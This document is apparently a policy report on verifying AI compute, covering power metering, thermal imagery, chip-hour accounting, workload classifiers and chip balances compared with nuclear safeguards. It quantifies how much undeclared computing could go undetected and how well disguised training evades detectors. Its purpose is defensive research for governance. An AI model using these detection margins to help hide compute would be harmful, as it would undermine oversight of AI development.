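Thermal imaging can distinguish a busy data hall from an empty one, which a count of chillers can't. According to public reports, the first 50 MW building at the cloud company Nebius's data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, had been operating since October 2025. On 9 March 2026, the analytics company SynMax flew a thermal drone over the site and found the rooftop cooling units all in place but uniformly cold. It concluded that the building was not yet energised (*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, 2026).

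*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, reaches a different conclusion about the same building. It uses the chillers visible in satellite images to date the first 25 MW to about October and the full 50 MW to January or February. Both firms sell their tracking data, and neither cites a meter reading. They could both be partly right, because a landlord may hand over a hall with working power and cooling before the tenant has switched on any servers, and such a hall would look finished but cold. The thermal image is more relevant to the power baseline, but it covers a single day, and SynMax used it only to judge whether the building was on or off, without estimating its power use in megawatts.

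Satellites may soon make it routine to compare a facility's predicted power use with observation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SatVu's thermal satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, resolves details down to 3.5 metres, which is probably fine enough to show heat from data halls and chillers. But nobody appears to have published a test on a data centre with a known power load.

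### Too high, too low, too early

If the meter at a declared site reads 143 MW instead of the predicted 130 MW, the operator may have installed 10,000 extra chips. It may also be keeping the declared chips busier, since a rise in utilisation from 0.75 to 0.82 would produce the same reading. A hot month or another tenant in the building would raise the reading too. Inspectors can check these explanations fairly quickly against job logs, weather records and the landlord's bills.

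Confusion over definitions can produce a much larger excess. OpenAI disclosed that it used about 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* concludes that this figure most likely covers only the computing equipment. The sites' total power would then be about 2.5 GW, using the typical ratio of total power to computing power of 1.3 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). An analyst who took the disclosed figure for total site power would find nearly 0.6 GW unexplained, enough to power about 440,000 H100s.

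Under export controls, a power reading below the prediction may be more serious than one above it, because the missing chips may be in another country. Usually the cause is more mundane, such as chips that are still in crates, idle for lack of customers, or powered by on-site gas turbines that the utility's meter doesn't record. Large sites also open in stages, and companies don't always make clear which stage an announced capacity refers to. Counting the racks would show whether the chips are there.

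A facility may also draw power before its declared opening date. Under a licensing rule, this could mean that training began without permission, but it could also come from the tests of electrical and cooling systems that engineers have to run before installing the servers. The size and shape of the load would help distinguish testing from training, as part of the checks on how a facility uses its chips. An analyst who has only images may miss an early start. Epoch AI cautions that when it first records a site above 1 GW, the true figure may already be 1.2 or 1.5 GW, because permits and sharp images become available only at intervals.

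### Ajman and Colossus

The study by the Federation of American Scientists compares public statements about two sites with images of them. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study and the database are not fully independent.

The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the builder, Khazna Data Centers, announced 20 halls of 5 MW each, 100 MW in all. It said that it had broken ground and that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. An image from the day before the announcement shows the site's perimeter and disturbed earth, so the first claim was true.

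On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. A fast building site can change a lot in 18 days, so that image alone would not refute the claim, but one from 22 August still shows bare foundation at the eastern end. As the study acknowledges, Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". In the April statement, Khazna also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images far better than the original date.

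The comparison at Ajman concerned building progress. The second site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, was already running, so the study could examine its power supply. Colossus has a capacity of 200,000 GPUs. If all of them drew as much power as H100s, the formula would predict about 260 MW.

The images show three substations. The local utility had labelled one as 8 MW and another, then still planned, as 150 MW. The third was roughly the same size as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred that its capacity was also about 150 MW. In May 2025 the utility stated that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had requested another 150 MW through a new substation, which supports the inference. But the estimate worked because the utility had already given the capacity of a similar substation nearby.

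A grid meter would have missed a good part of the power supply at xAI's Colossus data centre, because it came from generators on the site. Cleanview, a company that tracks data-centre construction, reports that Colossus started up in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 show 35. The study calls this a clear violation of the permit. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. The authorities approved 15 permanent ones in July, and an image from October shows 12.

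The subtraction works best in cases like this one. The permit gave the number of turbines, anyone could count those on site, and the difference of 20 was much too large to be a measurement error. Campaigners chartered an aeroplane to take the photographs, though according to the study, satellite images would have worked as well.

The estimate based on cooling equipment was much less precise. Epoch AI's model put Colossus at roughly 200 to 500 MW. This is in line with the published figure of 300 MW, as the study says, but the range is 300 MW wide. Since 200,000 H100s would draw 260 MW, a second cluster of that many chips could fit within the range.

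### Builders who miss their own dates

Khazna's missed date was not unusual. Of the 110 data-centre projects that the research firm Sightline Climate expected to open in 2025, 26 per cent were late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Sightline thought that as many as half of the world's projects could be delayed in 2026. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline counted up to 11 GW of capacity with no sign of construction.

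SynMax's satellite data from April also suggested possible construction delays, according to *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Oracle was due to have a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, ready for OpenAI in the second half of the year. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, with work visible on one. OpenAI and Oracle both said construction was on schedule.

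A more extreme case is Fermi America, which raised $746 million from investors for a giant campus near Amarillo, Texas. The company had planned to open the first million square feet by April 2026, and said on its website that the initial phase of construction was complete. The images in Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) show cleared land and no buildings. Fermi America's chief executive had said that work paused while the company waited for an air permit.

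Knuhtsen and colleagues think the headline figures are badly wrong. They argue that Sightline's list leans towards speculative projects, many from newcomers who announce a gigawatt before they have a customer or have ordered equipment. Over six months, their own forecasts of North American capacity at the end of 2026 moved by only about 1 per cent for the big cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5 per cent for colocation. They have a commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible. It doesn't make the announcements reliable, however. Their forecasts held steady because they had never believed the announced dates and instead judge each project by its permits, its equipment orders and the experience of its builder.

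Many of these companies missed their dates even though they had no inspectorate to deceive, so their record helps an inspector judge how often honest operators are late. Suppose that one declared site in a hundred has secretly sent its chips elsewhere and so is idle on its opening date, and that 26 per cent of the honest sites are also idle because they are late. Only about one idle site in 27 would then be a case of diversion. An authority that treated every missed date as suspicious would waste most of its effort, so it should ask operators to update their dates and check each update against the progress of construction.

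Operators tend to announce more than they have built because investors reward ambition. Optimism therefore makes it harder to explain a site with more equipment than its operator declared, as with the turbines in Memphis. A treaty that limited computing would instead give operators a reason to declare too little.

### With a meter and without one

For each kind of evidence, the last column of the table shows how many undeclared H100s could run at the site that declared 100,000 without pushing its power use outside the range. The first two margins are assumptions. The 10 per cent margin is the approximate combined error from errors of 5 per cent in server power, 8 per cent in utilisation and 3 per cent in PUE, if they are independent.

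| What the analyst has | Margin | Site power that would fit the declaration | Room for undeclared H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site meter, separate meter on the computing equipment, supervised load test | 5% | 124 to 137 MW | 5,000 |
| Site meter and a full declaration | 10% | 117 to 143 MW | 10,000 |
| Site meter, chip count and manufacturer's rating | No utilisation figure | Up to 174 MW | 33,000 |
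| Cooling equipment, as accurate as in 80% of cases | Factor of 1.4 | 93 to 182 MW | 40,000 |
| Cooling equipment, worst case | Factor of 2 | 65 to 260 MW | 100,000 |

The analyst can therefore reach the 5 per cent precision needed for the first 130 MW building, but only with the operator's cooperation. With a meter on the computing equipment, the analyst no longer has to account for the weather. In a load test, the operator would run a known job on a known number of chips while the inspector watched that meter. This would replace the manufacturer's rating with a measured value for those servers. Utilisation would then be the main uncertainty, and the operator's job logs could narrow it. The inspector would have to check the logs, since an operator with something to hide could overstate the utilisation they record.

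An outside estimate can refute a gross misstatement even without a meter. If a site declares 10,000 H100s but has cooling for 130 MW, it has at least five times the cooling capacity it should need, even if the estimate is off by a factor of two. An outside estimate can't confirm that a declaration is accurate, because with the same error, cooling that seems to match the declaration could support twice the declared number of chips.

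Even the best margin is a percentage of the site's power use, so more undeclared computing can go undetected at a larger site. At a campus that draws 1 GW, 5 per cent is 50 MW, enough to run about 38,000 H100s. A training run that reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days needs 4.2 MW, which is too little to detect even at the 130 MW site with every meter in place.

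## Checking what a declared facility is used for

An operator can run an undeclared job without installing a single extra chip. If a site declares 100,000 H100s and has exactly that number, an inspector's chip count will match the declaration whatever the chips are computing, and the power reading probably will too. To find out what the chips did, she needs compute accounting:

unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours in the period − declared jobs − idle time

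Subtracting the chip-hours recorded for declared jobs, idle time and repairs from the total available should leave close to zero. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the operator's records account for 61.2 million in declared jobs and 3.6 million in idle time and repairs, the remaining 7.2 million are 10 per cent of the total, equivalent to 10,000 chips working all month. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the whole site would do about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days (100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds). The unexplained tenth could therefore have done about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's notification threshold.

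The longer a run could last, the smaller the unexplained remainder has to be. At the same speed, 10^25 FLOP is 3.2 per cent of what the site can do in 90 days and 0.8 per cent of what it can do in a year. An inspector who leaves 5 per cent of the time unexplained every month can rule out a run of that size lasting one month, but not one spread over several months.

She could also keep the account in FLOP, the unit most of the rules use. But Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that the developer declares as 10^25 FLOP may therefore have taken 1.5 × 10^25 on the chips, and subtracting the declared figure would leave 5 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained at an honest site. Chip-hours avoid the problem if the operator records which chips worked on which job.

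Idle time is the easiest entry to check, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of 63 to 96 watts on an idle Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, which can draw 400 watts. Declared jobs are harder to check, because the inspector has to establish that each job ran, used the chip-hours claimed, and was the kind of work declared.

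### What an energy total can rule out

Every operation takes some energy, so a site's energy use limits how much computing it can have done. The limit is loose because the energy per operation varies. On the A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers that the chip was multiplying. Across number formats from 8 to 32 bits, the range was 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules. They used measurements like these to calculate how much undeclared computing a power record can't exclude:

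undeclared operations that would fit = uncertainty in the energy for declared work and overheads ÷ lowest energy per undeclared operation

The undeclared work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, so the estimate of hidden work falls to zero if declared jobs fully occupy the chips. In the worst case, it is 116 per cent of what the chips could do in the declared format over the whole period. It can exceed 100 per cent because an A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The calculation deliberately sets every uncertain quantity to the value least favourable to the inspector, but a workload the team built to check it still hid at least 41 per cent.

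More information narrows the range a great deal. If the inspector can have the declared work run again under known conditions, and the rules also restrict the operator in other ways, the figure falls to 5.9 per cent. For 100,000 H100s over 30 days, that would be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, assuming that the A100 results carry over. Even under the strictest conditions, an energy total could not rule out a notifiable training run at a site of this size. The calculation also assumes that the declared work really ran, which the inspector has to confirm by other means.

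### Shavit's scheme

Much of the thinking about how to confirm it goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). He proposed the following steps:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. It also computes a hash of the snapshot, a short code that identifies the data without revealing them.
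2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. It gives the inspectors hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, on site or at a neutral location. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to identify the run that produced those weights. The inspectors then have parts of the run recomputed, to check that the transcript really leads to the snapshot.
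5. From a transcript that passes, the inspectors can work out the total FLOP and check the data and the finished model against the rules.

A snapshot ties the declaration to a particular chip at a particular time. If a chip holds weights that no declared run can account for, the inspectors have found an undeclared run or a false transcript.

Inspectors don't have to visit every chip, only enough of them to find one from any large run. If they inspect once per period, Shavit's formula for the sample size is:

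chips to inspect = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−fT)))

Here p is the inspectors' desired chance of detection, q is the share of the site's chips that the run would need, f is the number of snapshots per chip per day, and T is the period in days. Even at peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days would need at least 3,900 of the 100,000 H100s, so q is 0.039. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the inspectors would have to examine about 62 chips a month for a 90 per cent chance of detection. Snapshots taken before the run passed 10^25 FLOP cannot prove that it did, because the developer could have stopped there. The 90 per cent chance therefore applies to a run that continues to twice that size.

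Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the whole world would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to catch runs of about 10^25 FLOP. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

He presented this as a list of problems to solve, and several remain open. Recomputing a whole run would take as much compute as the original, and the results would probably not match exactly. The firmware would also have to distinguish training from other uses of the same chips, such as climate modelling. According to Baker and colleagues, some of the hardware security the scheme needs is already common, but in 2025 they still listed reliable checks on recomputed code and data as an unsolved problem. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that no monitoring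 firmware could yet prove its integrity to an outsider.

### Telling training from other work

Most experiments since then have tackled the narrower question of whether measurements can show what kind of work a chip is doing. This should be possible because training and inference use the chip differently. Inference runs data forwards through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then an optimiser update, which changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update is what most distinguishes training. It mainly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

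Large training runs also make a building's power use rise and fall in a regular cycle, usually about once a second, as all the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. Customers' requests to a finished model arrive at random and produce no such cycle. The exchange of results would itself be a strong sign of training, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that this traffic stays on the cluster's internal network, where an outside observer can't see it. Average utilisation is less useful, since a popular chatbot can keep its chips as busy as a training run does.

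Researchers published four tests in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single chip. Kimpson (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) used the same kind of probe but compared its readings with recordings of the chip's declared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*) looked for the once-a-second rhythm in simulated power data for a whole site. All four teams also tested their methods on training they had disguised as something else.

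| Test | Data | Main result | Disguised training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on 9 models of Nvidia GPU, one reading a second | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from everything else | 92.2% on average for disguises new to the classifier, 43 to 87% for the hardest |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings on one H200, with 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work, for models new to the classifier | At least 99% for three disguises, 48 to 88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra test for the optimiser update |
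| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200, with one small language model | False alarms in 0.6% of recordings of declared text generation and 0.1% of idle ones | At least 99.9% |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated site | Simulated power data in five-minute periods | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | As low as 27% in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |

These are good results for such simple measurements, but a small error rate means many errors at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training in about 3 per cent of cases. At a site where 100,000 chips were all doing inference, it would flag about 3,000 of them. An inspector would therefore have to look for thousands of connected chips that show signs of training together. That should be easier than judging a single chip. The classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of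 the training that ran on several chips at once, though these runs used no more than eight chips.

The source of the readings matters as much as their accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari's readings come from software that the operator controls, so their results apply to a dishonest operator only if secure hardware guarantees that the readings are genuine. An inspector's own current probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

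Disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. At the simulated site, the most effective disguise would have required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train a model equally well, judging by small-scale training experiments. The extra computing helps the inspector both by slowing the disguised run and by adding chip-hours that the operator must explain.

Of the four, the simulated site is the closest to what an inspector would have in practice, which is one meter for a whole facility. It is also the least tested, and nobody has yet tried the method on measurements from a real cluster. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, far more than a utility needs for billing, with each reading averaged over no more than half a second. If 1 per cent of five-minute periods produced a false alarm, an honest site would set off about three a day,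 so Kimpson and colleagues used a stricter threshold for their day-long test. The method also detects any load with a regular cycle of about the right length, whether or not it is training.

### Comparing a chip with its own declaration

Three of the four tests check for training, but Kimpson's single-chip test checks for anything the operator did not declare, which makes it the most direct use of a baseline. He recorded the chip's current while it was idle, while it processed prompts and while it generated text. He fitted a statistical model to those recordings alone, with no examples of training, and the model raised an alarm whenever the current differed from the recorded patterns.

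On the test day, Kimpson mixed 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, into declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At a site with 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor, that rate would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would again have to look for groups of chips. The rate is uncertain because less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours was inference.

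The method depends on complete declarations. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. An honest operator that forgot to declare a type of work would therefore find out almost at once. A reference recording that contains undeclared training is more serious, because the monitor may then miss training it should flag. Kimpson advises inspectors to witness the recording, spread it over several days, and test the monitor afterwards with training runs that resemble the work they want to detect. A short recording from a single day was not enough, because a monitor that used one flagged 29 per cent of text generation on other days.

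An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Scientific computing set off the monitor nearly all the time, and so did a training run that discarded its results. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but proves nothing by itself.

His chip ran one small model with three kinds of declared work. A commercial site serves many models under changing demand, and inspectors would need recordings of all of them. He didn't test how much work making those recordings would take, or how well the monitor would detect work disguised specifically to evade it.

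### Inference that is part of training

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is inference. It can take up most of the computing, and developers often run it on different chips from those that update the weights.

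In reinforcement learning, chips that generate a model's attempts at tasks are running inference, so a classifier can correctly label their activity "inference" even though it is part of a training run. If four-fifths of a run of 10^25 FLOP went into attempts, a total based on the classifier's labels would include only 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The reports on the three tests on real chips don't list reinforcement learning among the types of training, so they do little to show how serious this problem is.

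A recital of the EU's AI Act counts generating synthetic data towards a model's training computation, which suggests that the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning should count as well. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an online working draft, raises but does not answer the question of how much covert inference and reinforcement learning would matter under a treaty. A declaration could at least state which inference jobs supply data to a training run. The inspector could then expect new weights to be sent regularly from the chips that update them to the chips that make the attempts, and a monitor on the internal network could check this.

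### A shared set of reference data

All these methods need examples from known jobs, and the published experiments used only a few chips at a time. AI companies have large clusters but are unlikely to publish detailed records of their jobs. One idea discussed in 2026 was that operators of publicly funded clusters could provide larger-scale examples by releasing their chips' telemetry (built-in readings such as power and temperature) with a label for each job. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, is a natural candidate because researchers have already used it to train Apertus, a language model with public weights and training data.

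How well such data would transfer to other sites is uncertain. Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another, with accuracy consistently above 90 per cent. When Kimpson tested the classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, however, the one they had hardened against disguises labelled every recording of his chip processing prompts as training, although both teams had used the same model of chip. A larger and more varied collection might prevent this kind of error. Inspectors would still need recordings from the inspected site, and they would learn nothing from volunteers' telemetry about operators who stayed out.

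### Recording traffic to compare with declared jobs

Power measurements can show the type of work, but not which model was running or for whom. The data entering and leaving a cluster contain much more of this information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would let inspectors check this traffic later without reading it at the time.

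Taps on every cable connecting the data centre to the outside world would compute hashes of all the traffic. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the original data. Later, the inspector would choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to submit the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would rerun the declared job and compare its output with the original traffic. The operator could not substitute different data, because the hashes would not match. The operator could also see every hash sent to the inspector, to make sure that nothing else leaked out.

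In such a system, an inspector can detect misreporting by checking a modest random sample of records. If a fraction m of the records is false, the chance that k samples include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − m)^k. With 3,200 samples, an inspector has a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

The percentage refers to records of traffic, however, not to computing. A cluster can train for a month and send out very little data. The device would show that the results of an undeclared job had not left through the monitored cables, but it would not directly show that no such job had run. To check that, Cankaya and colleagues suggest further taps on the cables between the chips, which they plan to describe in later work. The device is still a design, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as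 employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a complete system built around such taps. The operator would add a manifest to the hashes, stating for example that the traffic between two times contained the answer to a particular request. This would be the most detailed kind of declaration, with an entry for every piece of work. The draft argues that inspectors need this detail because they could learn little from total FLOP, or from the share of computing that goes to training, about compliance with rules such as a ban on unapproved models. That is true of those rules, but an account of chip-hours could be enough to check a simple cap on training. The system is meant to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

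### What cloud companies know about their customers

When developers rent their chips, the cloud company already has many of the records an inspector needs. It bills its customers, so it has to know who pays, how many chips each customer reserved and for how long. These records break the site's 72 million chip-hours down by customer, and the inspector can ask each customer what it did with its share. An answer is more credible if it agrees with the invoice.

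Governments have considered requiring these records by law. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the related executive order a year later. Under the UN Scientific Advisory Board's version, the cloud company would check for an official notification before granting access, which would also link each large rental to a declared training run.

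A billing record identifies the customer but not the work. If a customer describes a job as inference, the cloud company can check that claim against the chips' telemetry. These readings are more trustworthy than those from an inspection of the operator itself because, as Rahman and Tajdari explain, a customer controls only its own programs, while the cloud company controls the machines that take the readings. They also expect that a regulator looking for covert training would set the classifier to miss less, even if that meant more false alarms, while a cloud company would set it to avoid accusing legitimate customers.

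A cloud company sees only the work on its own machines, so it may know about only part of a job that a customer splits among several providers. Some of the largest developers also don't rent computing power from anyone. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres, so no outside company has billing records for that work.

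## Matching declared chips against chips produced and sold

Google's processors, called TPUs, leave a record outside the company because TSMC fabricates them and the chip company Broadcom reports revenue from selling them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates the TPUs' total computing power at almost 4 million H100-equivalents. If Google had to declare its chips, an inspector could compare its declaration with that estimate.

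The same comparison across all makers and owners is a chip balance:

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips retired or destroyed − declared holdings

For a single country, the analyst replaces the first term with domestic production plus imports minus exports. Suppose a country has acquired 1,000,000 AI chips. Its operators have scrapped 30,000 and declare 940,000, which leaves 30,000 unaccounted for. Because this is a small difference between two large numbers, a modest error in either can exceed it. If the number acquired is uncertain by 2 per cent, the number declared by 1 per cent and the number scrapped by 10 per cent, the combined error is about 22,000 chips, so most of the 30,000 may never have existed.

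| Term | Where the number can come from | Main errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Produced | Foundry and packaging output, memory shipments, makers' revenue | Faulty chips, unsold stock, uncertain prices |
| Imported and exported | Customs records, makers' sales by country | Vague product codes, re-exports, false descriptions |
| Retired or destroyed | Operators' scrap records, witnessed destruction | Few records, and an incentive to report working chips as scrap |
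| Declared holdings | Registers, company filings, counts on site | Chips in transit, double counting, missing declarations |

### Where the numbers come from

Only a few companies could supply the production figure. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory these packages need. An inspector with access to all of them could count at several stages and compare the results. An H100 uses five stacks of memory. If the memory makers shipped 5 million stacks for H100s and Nvidia reported making 900,000 of the chips, 500,000 stacks would be left over, enough for 100,000 unreported chips. Some of those stacks, though, would be spares or would have gone into packages that failed testing.

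Outside researchers don't have factory records, so Epoch AI works mainly from the makers' revenue and estimated average prices. Makers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data centre. The ownership figures also leave out Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30 per cent of its recent quarterly sales.

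Customs records can be checked against each other, since one country's recorded exports to another should roughly match the other's recorded imports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Customs statistics often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, but these rarely produce a sixfold difference.

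The analyst also has to choose a unit for counting chips. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes Chinese orders for 1.3 million H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. An H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's peak speed, so the orders come to only about 195,000 H100-equivalents. A balance in H100-equivalents shows how much computing is missing, but physical counts by model are more useful for finding it, because inspectors have to look for actual chips.

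Chip retirements are the least documented part of the count. To estimate how many chips the large cloud company CoreWeave holds, Epoch had to assume that CoreWeave scrapped about half of its 17,000 oldest chips in 2023. An operator could hide chips by reporting them as scrapped, so inspectors would have to witness the destruction or collect the remains.

CoreWeave also shows why a good declaration is useful. It told investors that it had 250,000 chips and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024. During 2025 it reported only megawatts, so Epoch AI had to infer the number of chips from Nvidia's sales mix. Epoch estimated that CoreWeave added between 237,000 and 258,000 chips that year, a range of about 4 per cent either side of the midpoint. Epoch thinks CoreWeave had also bought another 79,000 chips that were still waiting for power. If so, an inspector who counted only running servers would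 have missed 15 per cent of the company's chips.

Double counting is more dangerous than an omitted entry because it can hide missing chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use. If one of them and its cloud provider both declared the same 50,000 chips, another 50,000 could disappear without the declared total falling short of the number sold. Exactly one party should therefore declare each chip, and the owner is the natural choice.

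Even careful researchers can miscount chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that its ownership data had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of "Other" owners, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Epoch corrected the error nine days after launching the database. A government comparing declared chips with chips produced and sold would need to revise its figures as openly, because until a similar error was found, inspectors could be searching for 1 million H100-equivalents that didn't exist.

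### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have worked with balances like this since the 1970s. An operator of a plant that handles plutonium or uranium measures its stock at the start and end of each accounting period, along with everything that enters or leaves. The inspectors then check this sum, which they call material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

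The result is almost never exactly zero, even when no one has diverted any material. Some material sticks to pipes or ends up in waste, and repeated measurements differ slightly. Inspectors therefore ask whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain.

At a large plant, that test is too weak to rule out the theft of enough material for a bomb. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount that might be enough to make one nuclear weapon. If a plant separated 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and its measurements were accurate to 1 per cent, the error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

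This happened on a smaller scale at Tokai, an older Japanese plant. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that the plant's accounts were short by 206 kg after 25 years of operation, about 3 per cent of the plutonium it had separated. A review attributed much of the shortfall to waste and radioactive decay, and cut the unexplained amount to 59 kg. There was no sign of theft, but 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities.

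The same arithmetic applies to chips. A 1 per cent error in a world stock of 20.2 million is about 200,000 chips, as many as xAI's Colossus had in the earlier example. That many H100s could do 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, sixty times the EU's notification threshold. They could also fill more than 12,000 clusters of 16 chips, the smallest size that would have to be registered under any of the treaty proposals.

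Nuclear inspectors deal with the problem partly by dividing a plant into smaller areas and balancing each one more often, so that each measurement error applies to less material. They also use seals and cameras, which don't depend on the measurements. Both methods would work for chips. A quarterly balance for one model and one buyer might involve 20,000 chips, so a 1 per cent error would be 200 chips.

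Chips have another advantage over plutonium solution because they are separate objects. At an ordinary nuclear reactor, inspectors count numbered fuel assemblies and expect no discrepancy. Chips also have serial numbers. If packaging plants provided a list of every serial number and owners declared theirs, comparing the lists would identify each missing chip and probably its last known buyer. The 1 per cent error comes from estimating the number of chips from revenue, and much of it would disappear if the makers disclosed their records.

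### Knowing the owner and finding the chips

The best public balance is far from that standard. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to give a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million of which could be traced to a company that owned them. The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI describes Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as roughly a quarter of the world total. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace most of these and leave around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

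The bound is weaker than it looks because nobody traced individual chips. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending, which gives Microsoft about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 and Meta about 13 per cent. These are reasonable estimates of market share, but they can't show that a particular chip is where it should be. The estimate for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range wider than the million chips supposedly left over.

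Far fewer chips have been traced to a building than to an owner. The facilities Epoch had mapped contained about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 15 per cent of the world total. Roughly 12.7 million more had a known owner but no mapped location. This gap is less alarming than it sounds, because Epoch looked only for very large sites and an authority could ask owners such as Google or Microsoft for the remaining addresses. The authority's register would then have to show that the chips at those addresses add up to what each company bought.

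Ownership doesn't reveal the country either, since American companies build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore doesn't cover location. In October 2026, Epoch launched a newer database that uses customs records to estimate where chips went. Epoch estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold or made since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. These figures locate chips only by country, which may be enough to enforce an export control but not to direct inspectors to a site.

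### The case for following chips

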